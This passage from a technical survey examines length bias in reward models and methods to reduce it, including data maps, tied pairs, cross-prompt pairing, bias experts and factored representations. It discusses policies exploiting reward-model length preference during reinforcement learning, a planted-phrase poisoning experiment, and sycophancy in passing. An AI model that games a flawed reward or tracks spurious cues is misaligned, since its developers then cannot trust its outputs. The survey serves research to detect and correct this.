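| Confidence-based truncation | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |

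Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but accuracy fell to 52.6 percent. With about 1,600 test pairs, the standard error is 1.25 points, so this is only about two standard errors above chance. Accuracy should fall somewhat, because the test labels presumably favor long answers too, and a model that ignores length can't use that correlation. On Stack Exchange, the balanced model still got 61.9 percent right, so it had learned something other than length.

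On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. The helpful prompts may have produced answers with more content, so a model that rewards content would still score longer answers higher. The preference for longer answers may also have come from the base model. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the correlation, because it does not hold the rest of the answer fixed. Balancing also discarded at least 26 percent of the RLCD pairs, which by itself could have lowered accuracy.

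Augmentation was the only change that reduced the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The researchers did not design it to counter the effect of length, but it may do so indirectly. Augmentation adds pairs in which a chosen answer is the losing one, and chosen answers are longer on average, so the losing answer should be the longer one in somewhat more than half of the added pairs.

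Weakening the reward model's correlation with length did not always shorten the policy's answers. After reinforcement learning, answers averaged 112 tokens with the augmented RLCD model, compared with 94 with the standard model. On Stack Exchange, balancing shortened answers as intended, from an average of 203 tokens before reinforcement learning to 148 after it. A panel of language-model judges preferred the balanced policy's answers to the standard policy's 57 percent of the time.

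Changing the reinforcement learning step worked less well. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy, a penalty on length, a rule that excluded very long answers from training, and a rescaled reward. Four of the twelve combinations of method and dataset failed to raise the reward. In the other eight, answers were still longer than before reinforcement learning, and the reward was lower than with standard training.

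In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length. The judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting policies 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack Exchange and 64 percent on RLCD. With the trained reward models, the figures were 58, 58 and 63 percent. The judges may have favored length, but that cannot fully explain the results, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy produced even longer text, and the judges liked it less.

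Two smaller checks help locate the source of the bias. A reward model built on Llama 2 13B was only slightly more accurate, so a modest increase in size did not solve the problem. A reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data had a correlation with length of about −0.3, probably because refusals are often both short and harmless. This data was enough to produce a preference for shorter responses, whatever preference for length the base model may have had.

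### Why a data map does not show what a model learned first

Singhal and colleagues present their maps as an analysis of how length bias emerges during training. However, the maps cannot show whether reward models learn length first and then struggle to learn anything else, because averaging over epochs discards the order in which margins changed. If pair A's margins had fallen from 2.6 to 2.0 instead of rising from 2.0 to 2.6, its mean and standard deviation would be the same.

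Dropping the first epoch makes the problem worse. In the run by Christian and colleagues on Skywork data, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models stabilized before the end of the first epoch. If reliance on length stabilizes as early, the maps omit the most informative part of training. Two reward models that learned correctness and length in opposite orders during the first epoch would have identical maps if their margins were the same from epoch 2 on.

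The pattern could also appear without much learning after epoch 1. Any model whose margins depend mostly on length will produce it, since its large positive margins will occur when the longer answer won and its large negative margins when the shorter one won. The maps are good evidence that the confident predictions of these reward models tracked length on their training pairs. They do not show when that began, or how much of it was due to length itself rather than the content of longer answers.

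### Easy pairs and spurious features

Confidence-based truncation on WebGPT reduced the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.67. This is close to a direct test of whether easy pairs are easy only because they fit the length rule. If they were, training without them should have removed the bias. Another variant removed the easy pairs from RLCD, and in a new map the remaining pairs clustered more tightly around zero, as WebGPT's had. The researchers suggest that the easiest pattern had become harder to learn, and that this made the model more brittle.

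Easy pairs can be useful for training. The augmented pairs landed in the high-confidence part of the map, apart from the original data. Telling an on-topic answer from an off-topic one is easy, but relevance is a core feature, and learning it weakened the correlation with length. A developer who discarded all easy pairs would lose these too.

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well scores of this kind identify conflict examples, using image and text classifiers. It reports average precision, which is higher when conflict examples are nearer the top of the ranking. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of conflict examples in the data. On Waterbirds, ranking by forgetting events scored 23.9 percent, against 4.7 percent for a random ranking. On MetaShift, another image dataset, it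 scored 35.9 percent against 30.4. Ranking by early error scored substantially higher than a random ranking on all five datasets compared.

The shorter answer wins in 37 to 44 percent of preference pairs, so preference data resemble MetaShift more than Waterbirds with respect to length. Forgetting events might therefore be of little use for identifying the pairs in which the shorter answer wins. Early error might identify them better, but that would need testing on preference data. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that choosing difficult examples could reduce the bias in a dataset without reliably making a classifier trained on it robust.

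Once a network has memorized the exceptions, its loss is low on both aligned and conflict examples, so loss no longer separates them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead applies a fixed perturbation to each training image after training. Predictions on conflict examples flip far more often than those on aligned examples, apparently because the network fitted each conflict example individually instead of by a shared rule. Using this signal to rebalance Waterbirds raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, close to the 85.8 percent achieved with the true group labels. A reward model trained for one epoch may not have memorized enough for the method to work.

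A feature that is both easy to learn and spurious may still do little damage. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) separates harmful spurious features from benign ones, which do not hurt accuracy on new data, and monitors early training to detect the harmful kind. Length is harmful in a reward model if it outweighs correctness. Testing for this requires conflict pairs or edited answers as well as a data map.

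### Hard pairs and wrong labels

Hard examples in classification datasets are often mislabelled. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of hard preference pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model still has an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, so each pair has a margin.

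A pair's learned step is the point in training after which its margin stays above 0.4. Across 40 runs with four language models and different samples of the training data, the models learned 300 held-out pairs in a similar order. Finding the learned step takes a lot of compute because it requires evaluating the model after every update. The loss on held-out pairs gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.94.

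Models trained on only the easiest 50 or 60 percent of pairs performed better than models trained on all pairs. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40 percent did not help, so Gao and colleagues conclude that label noise is not the main problem. They argue that hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. In support of this, a model with 14 billion parameters did best with 81 percent of the data, while one with 3 billion did best with 64 percent.

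The flipping test is weaker than it seems, because flipping helps only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. If a third were wrong, flipping would leave two-thirds wrong. The researchers also ran this test on a small, high-quality dataset, although they note that their other dataset, UltraFeedback, contains mislabelled pairs and that hard examples did more damage there. The experiment rules out that most hard pairs in a clean dataset are mislabelled, but many still could be.

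Models could also learn pairs in a consistent order because they rely on the same cue. If every model started to favor long answers early in training, pairs with a shorter winner would be hard for all of them. Discarding the hardest pairs would then remove much of the evidence against favoring length. Gao and colleagues judged these experiments with ArmoRM, itself a reward model, so their win rates might not reveal this effect.

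*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, reports that some studies favor keeping easy pairs, with a large reward gap between the two answers, while others favor hard ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap in a DPO model's implicit rewards to choose 10 percent of the pairs for training reward models. The size of the gap does not show whether it comes from quality or from length, so the best choice could easily differ between datasets. This may be one reason the studies disagree.

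### Newer data maps of preference data

Lee, Kim and colleagues adapted the data map to preference data in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), but their map does not record training. They score all the answers to a prompt with a language-model judge, an already trained reward model or a measure of similarity to a reference answer, then plot the average score against the variance of the scores.

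With only two answers, the variance of their scores is the square of half the gap between them. If pairs A and B had score gaps equal to their mean margins, their variances would be 1.32 and 0.68. Squaring removes the sign, so this map would not show that the scorer's ranking matched the label in A but not in B.

The map is meant for choosing training data, and it sometimes works well. When Lee and colleagues used SimPO, a variant of DPO, to train Llama 3 8B on the third of UltraFeedback with high average scores and low variance, the model won 25.2 percent of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 17.5 percent after training on the full dataset. With ordinary DPO, the selected third gave no advantage, and the model won 17.7 percent compared with 18.2 percent for the full dataset.

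To find wrong labels, they compute the cosine similarity between the annotators' ratings and the scores. This test is not very sensitive when all the numbers are positive. If two answers have ratings of 5 and 4 but scores of 4 and 5, the similarity is still 0.98, even though the order is reversed.

A more basic problem is that the scorer may itself be biased. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared the labels in several open preference datasets with the scores of an independent reward model, and found that the two disagreed on a noticeable share of pairs in most task categories. The paper recommends using such scores to filter noisy data. But if the scorer favors long answers, many of the pairs it disagrees with will be correctly labelled pairs in which the shorter answer won, and removing them would strengthen the bias.

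### What a developer could record in a single epoch

Most reward models train too briefly for a conventional data map. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends exactly one epoch because reward models overfit quickly, and Singhal and colleagues used one or two for the models they applied to policies. In a single epoch, the model trains on each pair once. Pairs that come up early tend to have small margins simply because the model has learned little by then, so even comparing margins between pairs is misleading.

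The simplest alternative is to hold out some pairs and score them at intervals during the epoch. The model never trains on these pairs, so a rising margin cannot come from memorizing them. Swayamdipta and colleagues mention that their measures could use intervals of a few steps, but advise ignoring the first steps until training settles. Ignoring those steps would hide the order in which a reward model learns its features, though it is sensible for finding mislabelled examples.

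Averaging over many pairs reduces the noise without discarding those steps. The held-out pairs should include aligned and conflict versions of the same content, as in RM-Bench. Suppose that correctness adds $c$ to every margin, and that style adds $s$ in aligned pairs and subtracts $s$ in conflict pairs. If the average margins are $M_a$ for aligned pairs and $M_c$ for conflict pairs, then

$$c = \frac{M_a+M_c}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{M_a-M_c}{2}$$

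For example, suppose the average margins were 0.5 and −0.3 at step 100, and 1.4 and 0.4 at step 1,000. Then $c$ would have grown from 0.1 to 0.9, while $s$ would have grown only from 0.4 to 0.5. The model would have learned style first and correctness later, which an average over epochs 2 to 5 could not show. The calculation assumes that the two effects are additive and that style has the same effect in both kinds of pair.

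The extra compute would be modest. The 77,000 Skywork pairs that Christian and colleagues used make about 4,800 steps in batches of 16. Saving the model at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives 13 checkpoints by step 4,096, most of them well before the first checkpoint in that study. Scoring 1,000 held-out pairs at every checkpoint would take 13,000 evaluations, about a sixth as many as training does, and would not require computing gradients, which takes more compute than scoring.

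A developer could also record how edits to the training pairs affect the reward model's scores. *DynaCF* (2026) measures this at each step of reward model training. It rewrites the chosen response in ways meant to preserve its meaning, scores the rewrites with the current reward model, and measures how far the margin moves and whether the preference flips. It then gives less weight to pairs that are sensitive to these rewrites. If the rewrites preserve meaning, these measurements reflect the model's reliance on style better than the margin alone, and logging them would let a developer track how that reliance changes within the epoch.

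## Why unlimited preference data can leave spurious reliance, and how tied pairs reduce it

Scoring held-out pairs during training shows how a reward model's reliance on style changes, but not where it would settle with unlimited data. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) calculate that end point for a simple model. They conclude that some reliance generally remains, however much data of the same kind a developer collects. To reduce it, they propose adding randomly labeled pairs of equally good responses.

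### DPO with fixed features

The analysis concerns DPO, which, as Lambert explains, solves the same problem as RLHF. The policy $\pi$ starts as a copy of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the margin is

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}$$

and the loss is again $-\log\sigma(m)$. Training therefore makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference policy.

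Moya and colleagues assume a log-linear policy, in which a response's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$. Here $\phi$ is a fixed list of the response's features and $\theta$ is the list of their weights. The normalizing constants cancel in the margin, which leaves

$$m = \beta\, w\cdot\Delta$$

where $w$ is the change in the weights from the reference policy, and $\Delta$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. A reward model with a linear head on fixed activations has the same margin, with $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy. The results therefore apply to it too, and the examples below use $\beta = 1$.

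### Two sources of spurious weight

When margins are small, the loss is close to a quadratic:

$$-\log\sigma(m) \approx \log 2 - \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

At a margin of 1, this gives 0.318, while the exact loss is 0.313. Let $\mu$ be the average of $\Delta$ over all pairs, and let $\Sigma$ be its second-moment matrix, which contains the average product of every two entries of $\Delta$. The average loss is then $\log 2 - \frac{1}{2}w\cdot\mu + \frac{1}{8}w^\top\Sigma w$, which is lowest at

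$$w = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

Suppose correctness is the core feature and length is the spurious one, with both scaled so that their squared differences average 1. If the mean differences are 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for length, and the two differences are unrelated (so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix), the weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for length. The model rewards length because chosen responses are slightly longer on average. Moya and colleagues call this mean bias.

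They call the other source correlation leakage. Suppose chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, but the product of the length and correctness differences averages 0.5. The model then learns weights of 1.07 for correctness and −0.53 for length, so it penalizes length. The chosen response tends to be longer when it is much more correct, and shorter when the annotator has picked the less correct response. Penalizing length therefore lowers margins that are already high and raises those that are too low, which reduces the loss.

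With one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight is

$$w_s = \frac{2(\Sigma_{cc}\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

Because of the minus sign, a positive correlation between length and correctness pushes the model toward penalizing length. In this approximation, a reward model favors length only if chosen responses are longer than their extra correctness would predict.

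$\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe the distribution the pairs come from, so a larger sample estimates them more precisely but does not change them. Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall on a new distribution into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and an error due to the shift, which does not shrink with more pairs. In the experiments of Marty and colleagues, more data led networks to use more complex features. A log-linear model cannot respond this way because it cannot build new features.

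The leftover weight matters only if the relation between length and quality changes after training. Reinforcement learning can easily change it by rewarding the policy for length. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a length weight of 0.2, an ideally optimised policy multiplies the odds of a response one unit longer by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4.

### When the two sources cancel

Under the theorem, the spurious weight is nonzero unless mean bias and correlation leakage cancel exactly. Exact cancellation has probability zero if the means and correlations vary freely, so Moya and colleagues treat it as a coincidence, but it also occurs in a simple and important case.

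Suppose the labels depend only on correctness, and length rises by half a unit, on average, for each unit of correctness. The chosen response's average advantage is then 0.4 in correctness and 0.2 in length, and the cross-term is 0.5. The formula gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of exactly 0. Length correlates with the label, but it adds no information beyond what correctness provides. The exact loss also gives length zero weight when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with core features alone.

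The example contradicts the claim in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a forum post about the paper, that preference training makes models care about every feature that correlates with true value. Some spurious weight does remain, however, if annotators reward length for its own sake, if the relation between length and correctness is not linear, or if the model measures correctness imperfectly.

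The most important of these for reward models is probably that their activations record correctness imperfectly. Suppose the activations record correctness with enough noise to double its average squared difference, from 1 to 2. With everything else unchanged, the weights become 0.34 for correctness and 0.23 for length, because length is now useful evidence about correctness. More pairs would not change these weights, but a base model that represents correctness better would.

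The restriction to small margins also matters because the theorem describes a model whose weights stay small. Thornley and colleagues assume that labels never favor the worse response. If quality is also a linear function of core features that the model can see, some set of weights ranks every pair correctly, and the exact loss keeps falling as those weights grow. With unlimited data and training, the spurious feature's share of the weights should then shrink toward zero, provided the data include close pairs in which that feature favors the worse response.

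One of the paper's simulations seems to contradict this. Its labels depended only on core features, yet accuracy with the spurious features reversed stayed just below chance as the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs. But the simulation capped the overall size of the weights, which tends to spread weight across correlated features and may explain part of the result.

### How tied pairs reduce the weight

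A tied pair contains two responses of equal quality that differ in spurious features. The developer either picks the winner at random or includes the pair twice, once with each label. With both labels, the loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \log(1+e^{m})$$

which is lowest at a margin of zero. If the two responses differ only in length, the model can reach that margin only by giving length no weight.

In the quadratic approximation, tied pairs add nothing to the mean because their random labels cancel, but they add to the spurious second moment, $\Sigma_{ss}$, so any weight on length increases the loss more. The table below shows how the examples change when $\Sigma_{ss}$ rises from 1 to 4, assuming the model represents the responses in each tied pair as equally correct.

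| Example | Weights on correctness and length | With tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.05 |
| Correlation leakage | 1.07, −0.53 | 0.85, −0.11 |
| Exact cancellation | 0.80, 0 | 0.80, 0 |
| Noisy view of correctness | 0.34, 0.23 | 0.39, 0.05 |

Tied pairs shrink the length weight toward zero, whether it is positive or negative. They also move the correctness weight toward the value it would have if the model could not use length, which is 0.80 in the correlation example.

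The paper's general formula agrees with these figures. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is ordinary pairs, and the spurious second moment is $\lambda_0$ in ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in tied pairs, the spurious weights shrink to at most

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of their original size. The table corresponds to equal numbers of ordinary and tied pairs, with $\lambda_0 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 3$, which gives a limit of one quarter. Mean bias shrinks to exactly that, and correlation leakage shrinks to one fifth. In simulations with five core and five spurious features, the weights closely followed the formula.

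With several spurious features, the proof needs an extra condition on how the tied pairs interact with the rest of the data. Tied pairs can also increase the weight on one spurious feature while reducing the weight on another. Suppose length and lists each have a mean difference of 0.1 and a weight of 0.13, and their cross-term is 0.5. If tied pairs vary only in length and raise length's second moment to 4, the length weight falls to 0.03, but the list weight rises to 0.19. Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar substitution when they penalized length in a policy. Thornley and colleagues recommend tied pairs that vary in many ways, which would reduce this risk and could also weaken unidentified cues.

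In DPO, $w$ measures change from the reference policy, and tied pairs push that change toward zero. If the reference policy already writes overlong answers, tied pairs don't correct this. In a reward model, tied pairs push the difference between the two answers' scores toward zero, so they should also reduce a preference for length inherited from the base model.

### Experiments with neural networks and a language model

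Moya and colleagues tested tied pairs on a small neural network that scored each item and was trained with the same pairwise loss as a reward model. Its input was a scrambled mixture of core and spurious features. With ordinary pairs alone, its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on aligned pairs than on conflict pairs. When a quarter of the data was tied pairs, the gap fell to about 45 points.

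Another test of the network reversed the spurious correlation. Ordinary training gave about 25 percent accuracy, and increasing the data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. With tied pairs, accuracy reached about 70 percent, but only the larger training sets showed a benefit.

This experiment resembles the example in which the model's information about correctness is noisy. The core features contained about as much noise as signal, while one shortcut had a signal 40 times as strong as its noise. Using the shortcut therefore helped the network predict labels on its training distribution. No known cue in preference data predicts quality as reliably.

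The language-model experiment trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to choose the better of two hotels for a user. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer. Other details, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees, did not affect it but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. The researchers trained the model with DPO for one epoch on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with enough tied pairs added to make up 30 percent of the data. The tied hotels were only approximately equal in quality.

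| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With tied pairs, spurious details following quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With tied pairs, strongly contrasting spurious details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In a separate set of runs, making tied pairs 10 percent of the data raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11.4 points, and making them half the data raised it by 22.3 points.

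The runs with tied pairs had more training data, which might explain some of the gain. Against this, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* reports that extra ordinary pairs did not help the small network, and that the kind of tied pair mattered for Llama. The comparison between kinds of tied pair is good evidence because both runs had the same amount of data, but it accounts for about 10 of the 22.5 points gained on the reversed test. The other 12.7 points also appeared with the less useful tied pairs, and only a Llama run with more ordinary pairs would show how much of that came from the extra data.

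In an earlier study, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that near-ties had a drawback. They note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO. They tested the effect of keeping such pairs on translation with BLOOMZ, a 7-billion-parameter model. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and paired the best with the worst, by an automatic quality score. They then added the pair with the closest scores, labelling the slightly better translation as the winner.

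Adding tied pairs kept the policy closer to the reference policy but made its translations worse. In one test with $\beta = 0.1$, the average margin on clear held-out pairs fell from 8.2 to 2.4. Two variants of DPO that treat a tie as a separate outcome avoided the loss in quality.

Chen and colleagues did not randomize the labels or choose pairs for their spurious differences, so their experiment did not test tie training. But it shows a possible drawback that the hotel experiment could have missed. Ranking accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay at 92 percent while the margins shrink. A developer should therefore check the quality of the policy's answers as well as its ranking accuracy.

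### Who decides that two responses are equal?

Training on tied pairs requires a way to identify them. Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators declare a tie, or asking a language model to rewrite a response without changing its quality and having people or models check the result. One reader objected in the post's discussion that this amounts to removing the spurious correlation from the dataset, which seemed like cheating. A co-author replied that the method does change the dataset, but in an especially easy way.

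A more serious objection was that some responses only look good to a fallible judge. Such a judge would produce pairs tied on apparent quality, so training on them could not teach a model to prefer true quality. The reader gave an example in which a quick judgment correlates with true quality at 0.8 and a careful judgment at 0.95, but their errors tend to be the same. Training on pairs tied on the careful judgment might then weaken reliance on features that mislead only the quick judgment. The author agreed that tie training could not improve on the best judgment available, and said that it addresses models that learn the wrong lesson from correct preferences, not preferences that are wrong.

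The mean-bias example shows that a biased judge can make the method fail completely. Suppose the judge counts one extra unit of length as worth a quarter of a unit of correctness. The judge will then call two responses tied when one is a unit longer and a quarter of a unit less correct. A model with a weight of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on length already gives these responses equal scores, because $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$. Training on such pairs would leave the length weight at 0.2, no matter how many the developer added.

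A careful judge could instead label the slightly better response in each near-tie as the winner. Thornley and colleagues argue that this takes more work and is risky, because spurious features are most likely to sway a judge when the responses are nearly equal. Random labeling doesn't require the judge to decide which response is slightly better.

Developers could also collect more conflict pairs, which teach the model about quality as well. But developers have to know which feature to target, and too many conflict pairs can turn a preference for length into an aversion to it. Tied pairs stop having an effect once the weight on the spurious feature reaches zero.

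Conflict pairs reduce a small bias much faster than tied pairs do. If length adds 0.2 to the margin and the core feature's contribution is negligible, a conflict pair pulls against length with strength 0.55, while a tied pair with a random label averages 0.05. If length adds 3, the strengths are 0.95 and 0.45. Thornley and colleagues say that tied pairs nearly match conflict pairs when the bias is large, which is true if each tied pair appears with both labels and so uses two training examples.

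### What the result implies for stopping early or training longer

The formula $w = 2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ gives the end point of training and not the path to it. For small margins and fixed features, however, the same approximation also gives the path under gradient descent:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\Sigma w}{4}$$

In the mean-bias example, both weights grow at the same relative speed, so the weight on correctness stays four times the weight on length throughout training. Stopping early makes both weights smaller without changing their ratio. With correlation leakage, the weight on length starts at zero and becomes more negative throughout training, so stopping early limits the reliance on length.

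In the cancellation example, stopping training early leaves a bias toward length that further training would remove. At the first step, the length weight grows half as fast as the correctness weight, because only the average differences matter when every margin is zero. The length weight peaks at 0.15, when the correctness weight is 0.49, and then declines to zero.

One of the paper's simulations followed a similar path. Its labels depended only on core features, which correlated with the spurious ones. Over 15,000 steps, the spurious weights rose past the predicted level and then drifted down, but they were still above it at the end. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins too large for the approximation to be accurate, but the weights may also have needed more time to fall.

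Tied pairs don't prevent the initial rise in the reward for length. At a margin of zero, their two possible labels push the model equally in opposite directions, so they begin to counteract length only after the model has started to reward it. Adding them later might therefore work as well as including them from the start, at least when the features are fixed. In a network that is still forming its features, an early preference for length could affect what it learns next. Moya and colleagues did not vary when the tied pairs entered training, and they report only end-of-training results for the neural network and Llama.

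## Preventing reliance from the start of training

Tied pairs begin to work only after a model has started to reward length. Other methods try to prevent the preference from forming by changing the training pairs, the network or each pair's weight. Some of these methods require the developer to name the cue in advance, while others need only an assumption about what kind of cue it is.

### Pairing responses across prompts

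In an ordinary preference pair both responses answer the prompt, so a model can often pick the winner without using the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) starts from this weakness. In its causal graph, the label can depend on a contextual signal (how well each response serves the prompt) and on artifacts (properties of the responses alone, such as length, bold text or a stock opening phrase). A good reward model would use only the contextual signal, but if the signal and the artifacts always rise and fall together, ordinary pairs cannot show which one the labels depend on.

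Their method, RRM (for robust reward model), borrows responses from other prompts. Shuffling the dataset twice links each prompt to two others, which gives it six responses: its own chosen and rejected ones and four borrowed ones. Six responses make 15 pairs, and the original is one of them. Two rules label the other 14:

- In the eight pairs that match one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one, the prompt's own response wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
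- In the six pairs that match two borrowed responses, the label is a tie.

Suppose the longer response won 60 percent of the original pairs. In the eight new pairs with a winner, the prompt's own chosen and rejected responses are each paired with two borrowed winners and two borrowed losers. The prompt's own responses and the borrowed ones come from the same pool, so the longer response wins half of these pairs. Over all nine pairs with a winner, the longer response wins about 51 percent of the time. The same calculation applies to any artifact, including one nobody has thought of.

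Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model much, so Liu and colleagues used an ordinary model, which had already acquired the reliance, to select harder ones. They trained this model from Gemma 2 9B on the 700,000 original pairs and ran it on a random half of the 9.8 million new ones. They then trained RRM on the original pairs and about 1.7 million new pairs on which the ordinary model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2.

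| | Ordinary model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average accuracy | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| DPO policy, win rate against GPT-4 | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| DPO policy, win rate adjusted for length | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| DPO policy, average answer in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

RRM was trained on more than three times as many examples as the ordinary model, and no comparison run used that many ordinary pairs, so extra training may account for some of the gain. The ties contributed little. Without them, the length-adjusted win rate fell only to 51.7 percent, and the score on MT-Bench, another benchmark, rose from 8.31 to 8.44. This is weak evidence against the tied pairs of Moya and colleagues, because a tie between two irrelevant answers differs from a tie between two equally good ones.

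The method needs no list of cues, but it assumes that the cues do not depend on the prompt. Sycophancy breaks this assumption because it depends on the opinion the user expressed. In the new pairs, a sycophantic answer is always preferred to the borrowed one, so these pairs do nothing to discourage sycophancy. The new pairs also treat some real faults, such as false statements, as artifacts because a reader can spot them without seeing the prompt. That might explain part of the drop in reasoning accuracy, though Liu and colleagues suggest only that artifacts matter less in math and code.

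Their paper also states, as a proposition, that training on the enlarged dataset removes the artifact's influence. That seems too strong. A model could fit every new pair and still reward length, but only in on-topic answers. It would give two off-topic answers equal scores, score any on-topic answer above them, and score the longer of two on-topic answers higher. But this rule is more complicated than "longer is better", and networks tend to learn complicated rules later, which may be why the method works as well as it does. The simpler random-pair augmentation in the length study by Singhal and colleagues had a similar partial effect, halving the correlation on WebGPT.

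In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate new response pairs that separate content quality from verbosity. To do this, a developer has to know beforehand that length is the problem.

### A separate expert or head for length

Another approach leaves the data unchanged and trains a second model to learn the spurious cue. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model as the main expert and a 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ model as the bias expert. The bias expert had a higher learning rate, and random noise in its input removed much of the meaning but left the length detectable. They multiplied the two experts' outputs and applied the usual pairwise loss to the result. During reinforcement learning, they used only the main expert.

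Multiplying two experts' probabilities amounts to adding their margins. If the longer response wins 63 percent of pairs, the loss is lowest when length contributes 0.53 to the total margin. If the bias expert supplies all of that 0.53, the gradients from aligned and conflict pairs cancel, so training doesn't push the main expert toward length on net.

However, the loss would be just as low if the main expert supplied the 0.53, or if the two experts shared it. The objective doesn't assign length to the bias expert, so the method depends on that expert learning it first. This is why the bias expert is a small model with a high learning rate. It also means that the developer doesn't have to name the cue, but does have to assume that a small model with blurred input will learn it faster than a large one. After training, the main expert's rewards varied less with length than an ordinary reward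 model's did.

ODIN, a method from 2024, avoids the need for a second model by putting two linear heads on one network. The training loss rewards correlation between the length head's score and the token count, and penalizes it for the quality head's score. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning. Because the loss includes the token count, ODIN does not depend on which head learns faster. However, the developer must specify the cue, and ODIN does not address other cues.

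### Splitting the representation without naming a cue

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the cue. In their design, CausalRM, an encoder turns the final activation vector $h$ into two new vectors, $z_c$ for causal factors and $z_n$ for everything else. The reward head reads only $z_c$. Besides the usual preference loss, training includes several other terms:

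- An information penalty limits how much $z_c$ can carry over from $h$.
- A reconstruction penalty requires a decoder to rebuild $h$ from $z_c$ and $z_n$ together, so that neither vector becomes empty.
- An adversarial head tries to predict the preferred response from $z_n$. Its gradient reaches the encoder with the sign reversed, so the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.
- A further penalty keeps $z_n$ close to a standard normal distribution.

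Scoring a response requires neither the decoder nor the adversarial head, so a developer can drop both after training.

Because length predicts the labels in most preference data, the adversarial term makes the encoder remove it from $z_n$. The reconstruction penalty then favors storing it in $z_c$, where the reward head can use it. Only the information penalty counters this, and it discards whatever adds little to predicting the label, whether or not that is spurious. This suggests that CausalRM will drop weak or redundant cues and keep strong ones.

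CausalRM did better on a strong planted cue. The researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 percent of chosen responses and 20 percent of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the chosen one 94 percent of the time. They then tested the models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with the phrase added to a random 30 percent of responses. An ordinary reward model scored 59.2 percent, 11.4 points less than one trained on clean data. CausalRM scored 70.6 percent, 1.7 points less than when it was trained on clean data.

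The evidence on length is weaker. CausalRM's average reward on math solutions hardly changed with length, while the other models scored long solutions lower. But the test used only chosen solutions, so it does not show whether length could still outweigh correctness.

After reinforcement learning on math, policies trained with CausalRM answered 74.0 percent of in-distribution questions correctly, compared with 67.8 percent for policies trained with an ordinary reward model. Policies trained with InfoRM, an earlier design with the information penalty but no second vector, scored 48.0 percent, below the starting policy's 66.9 percent. Limiting the information that reaches the reward head is evidently risky if the limit removes information the head needs.

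### Reward models that ignore the image

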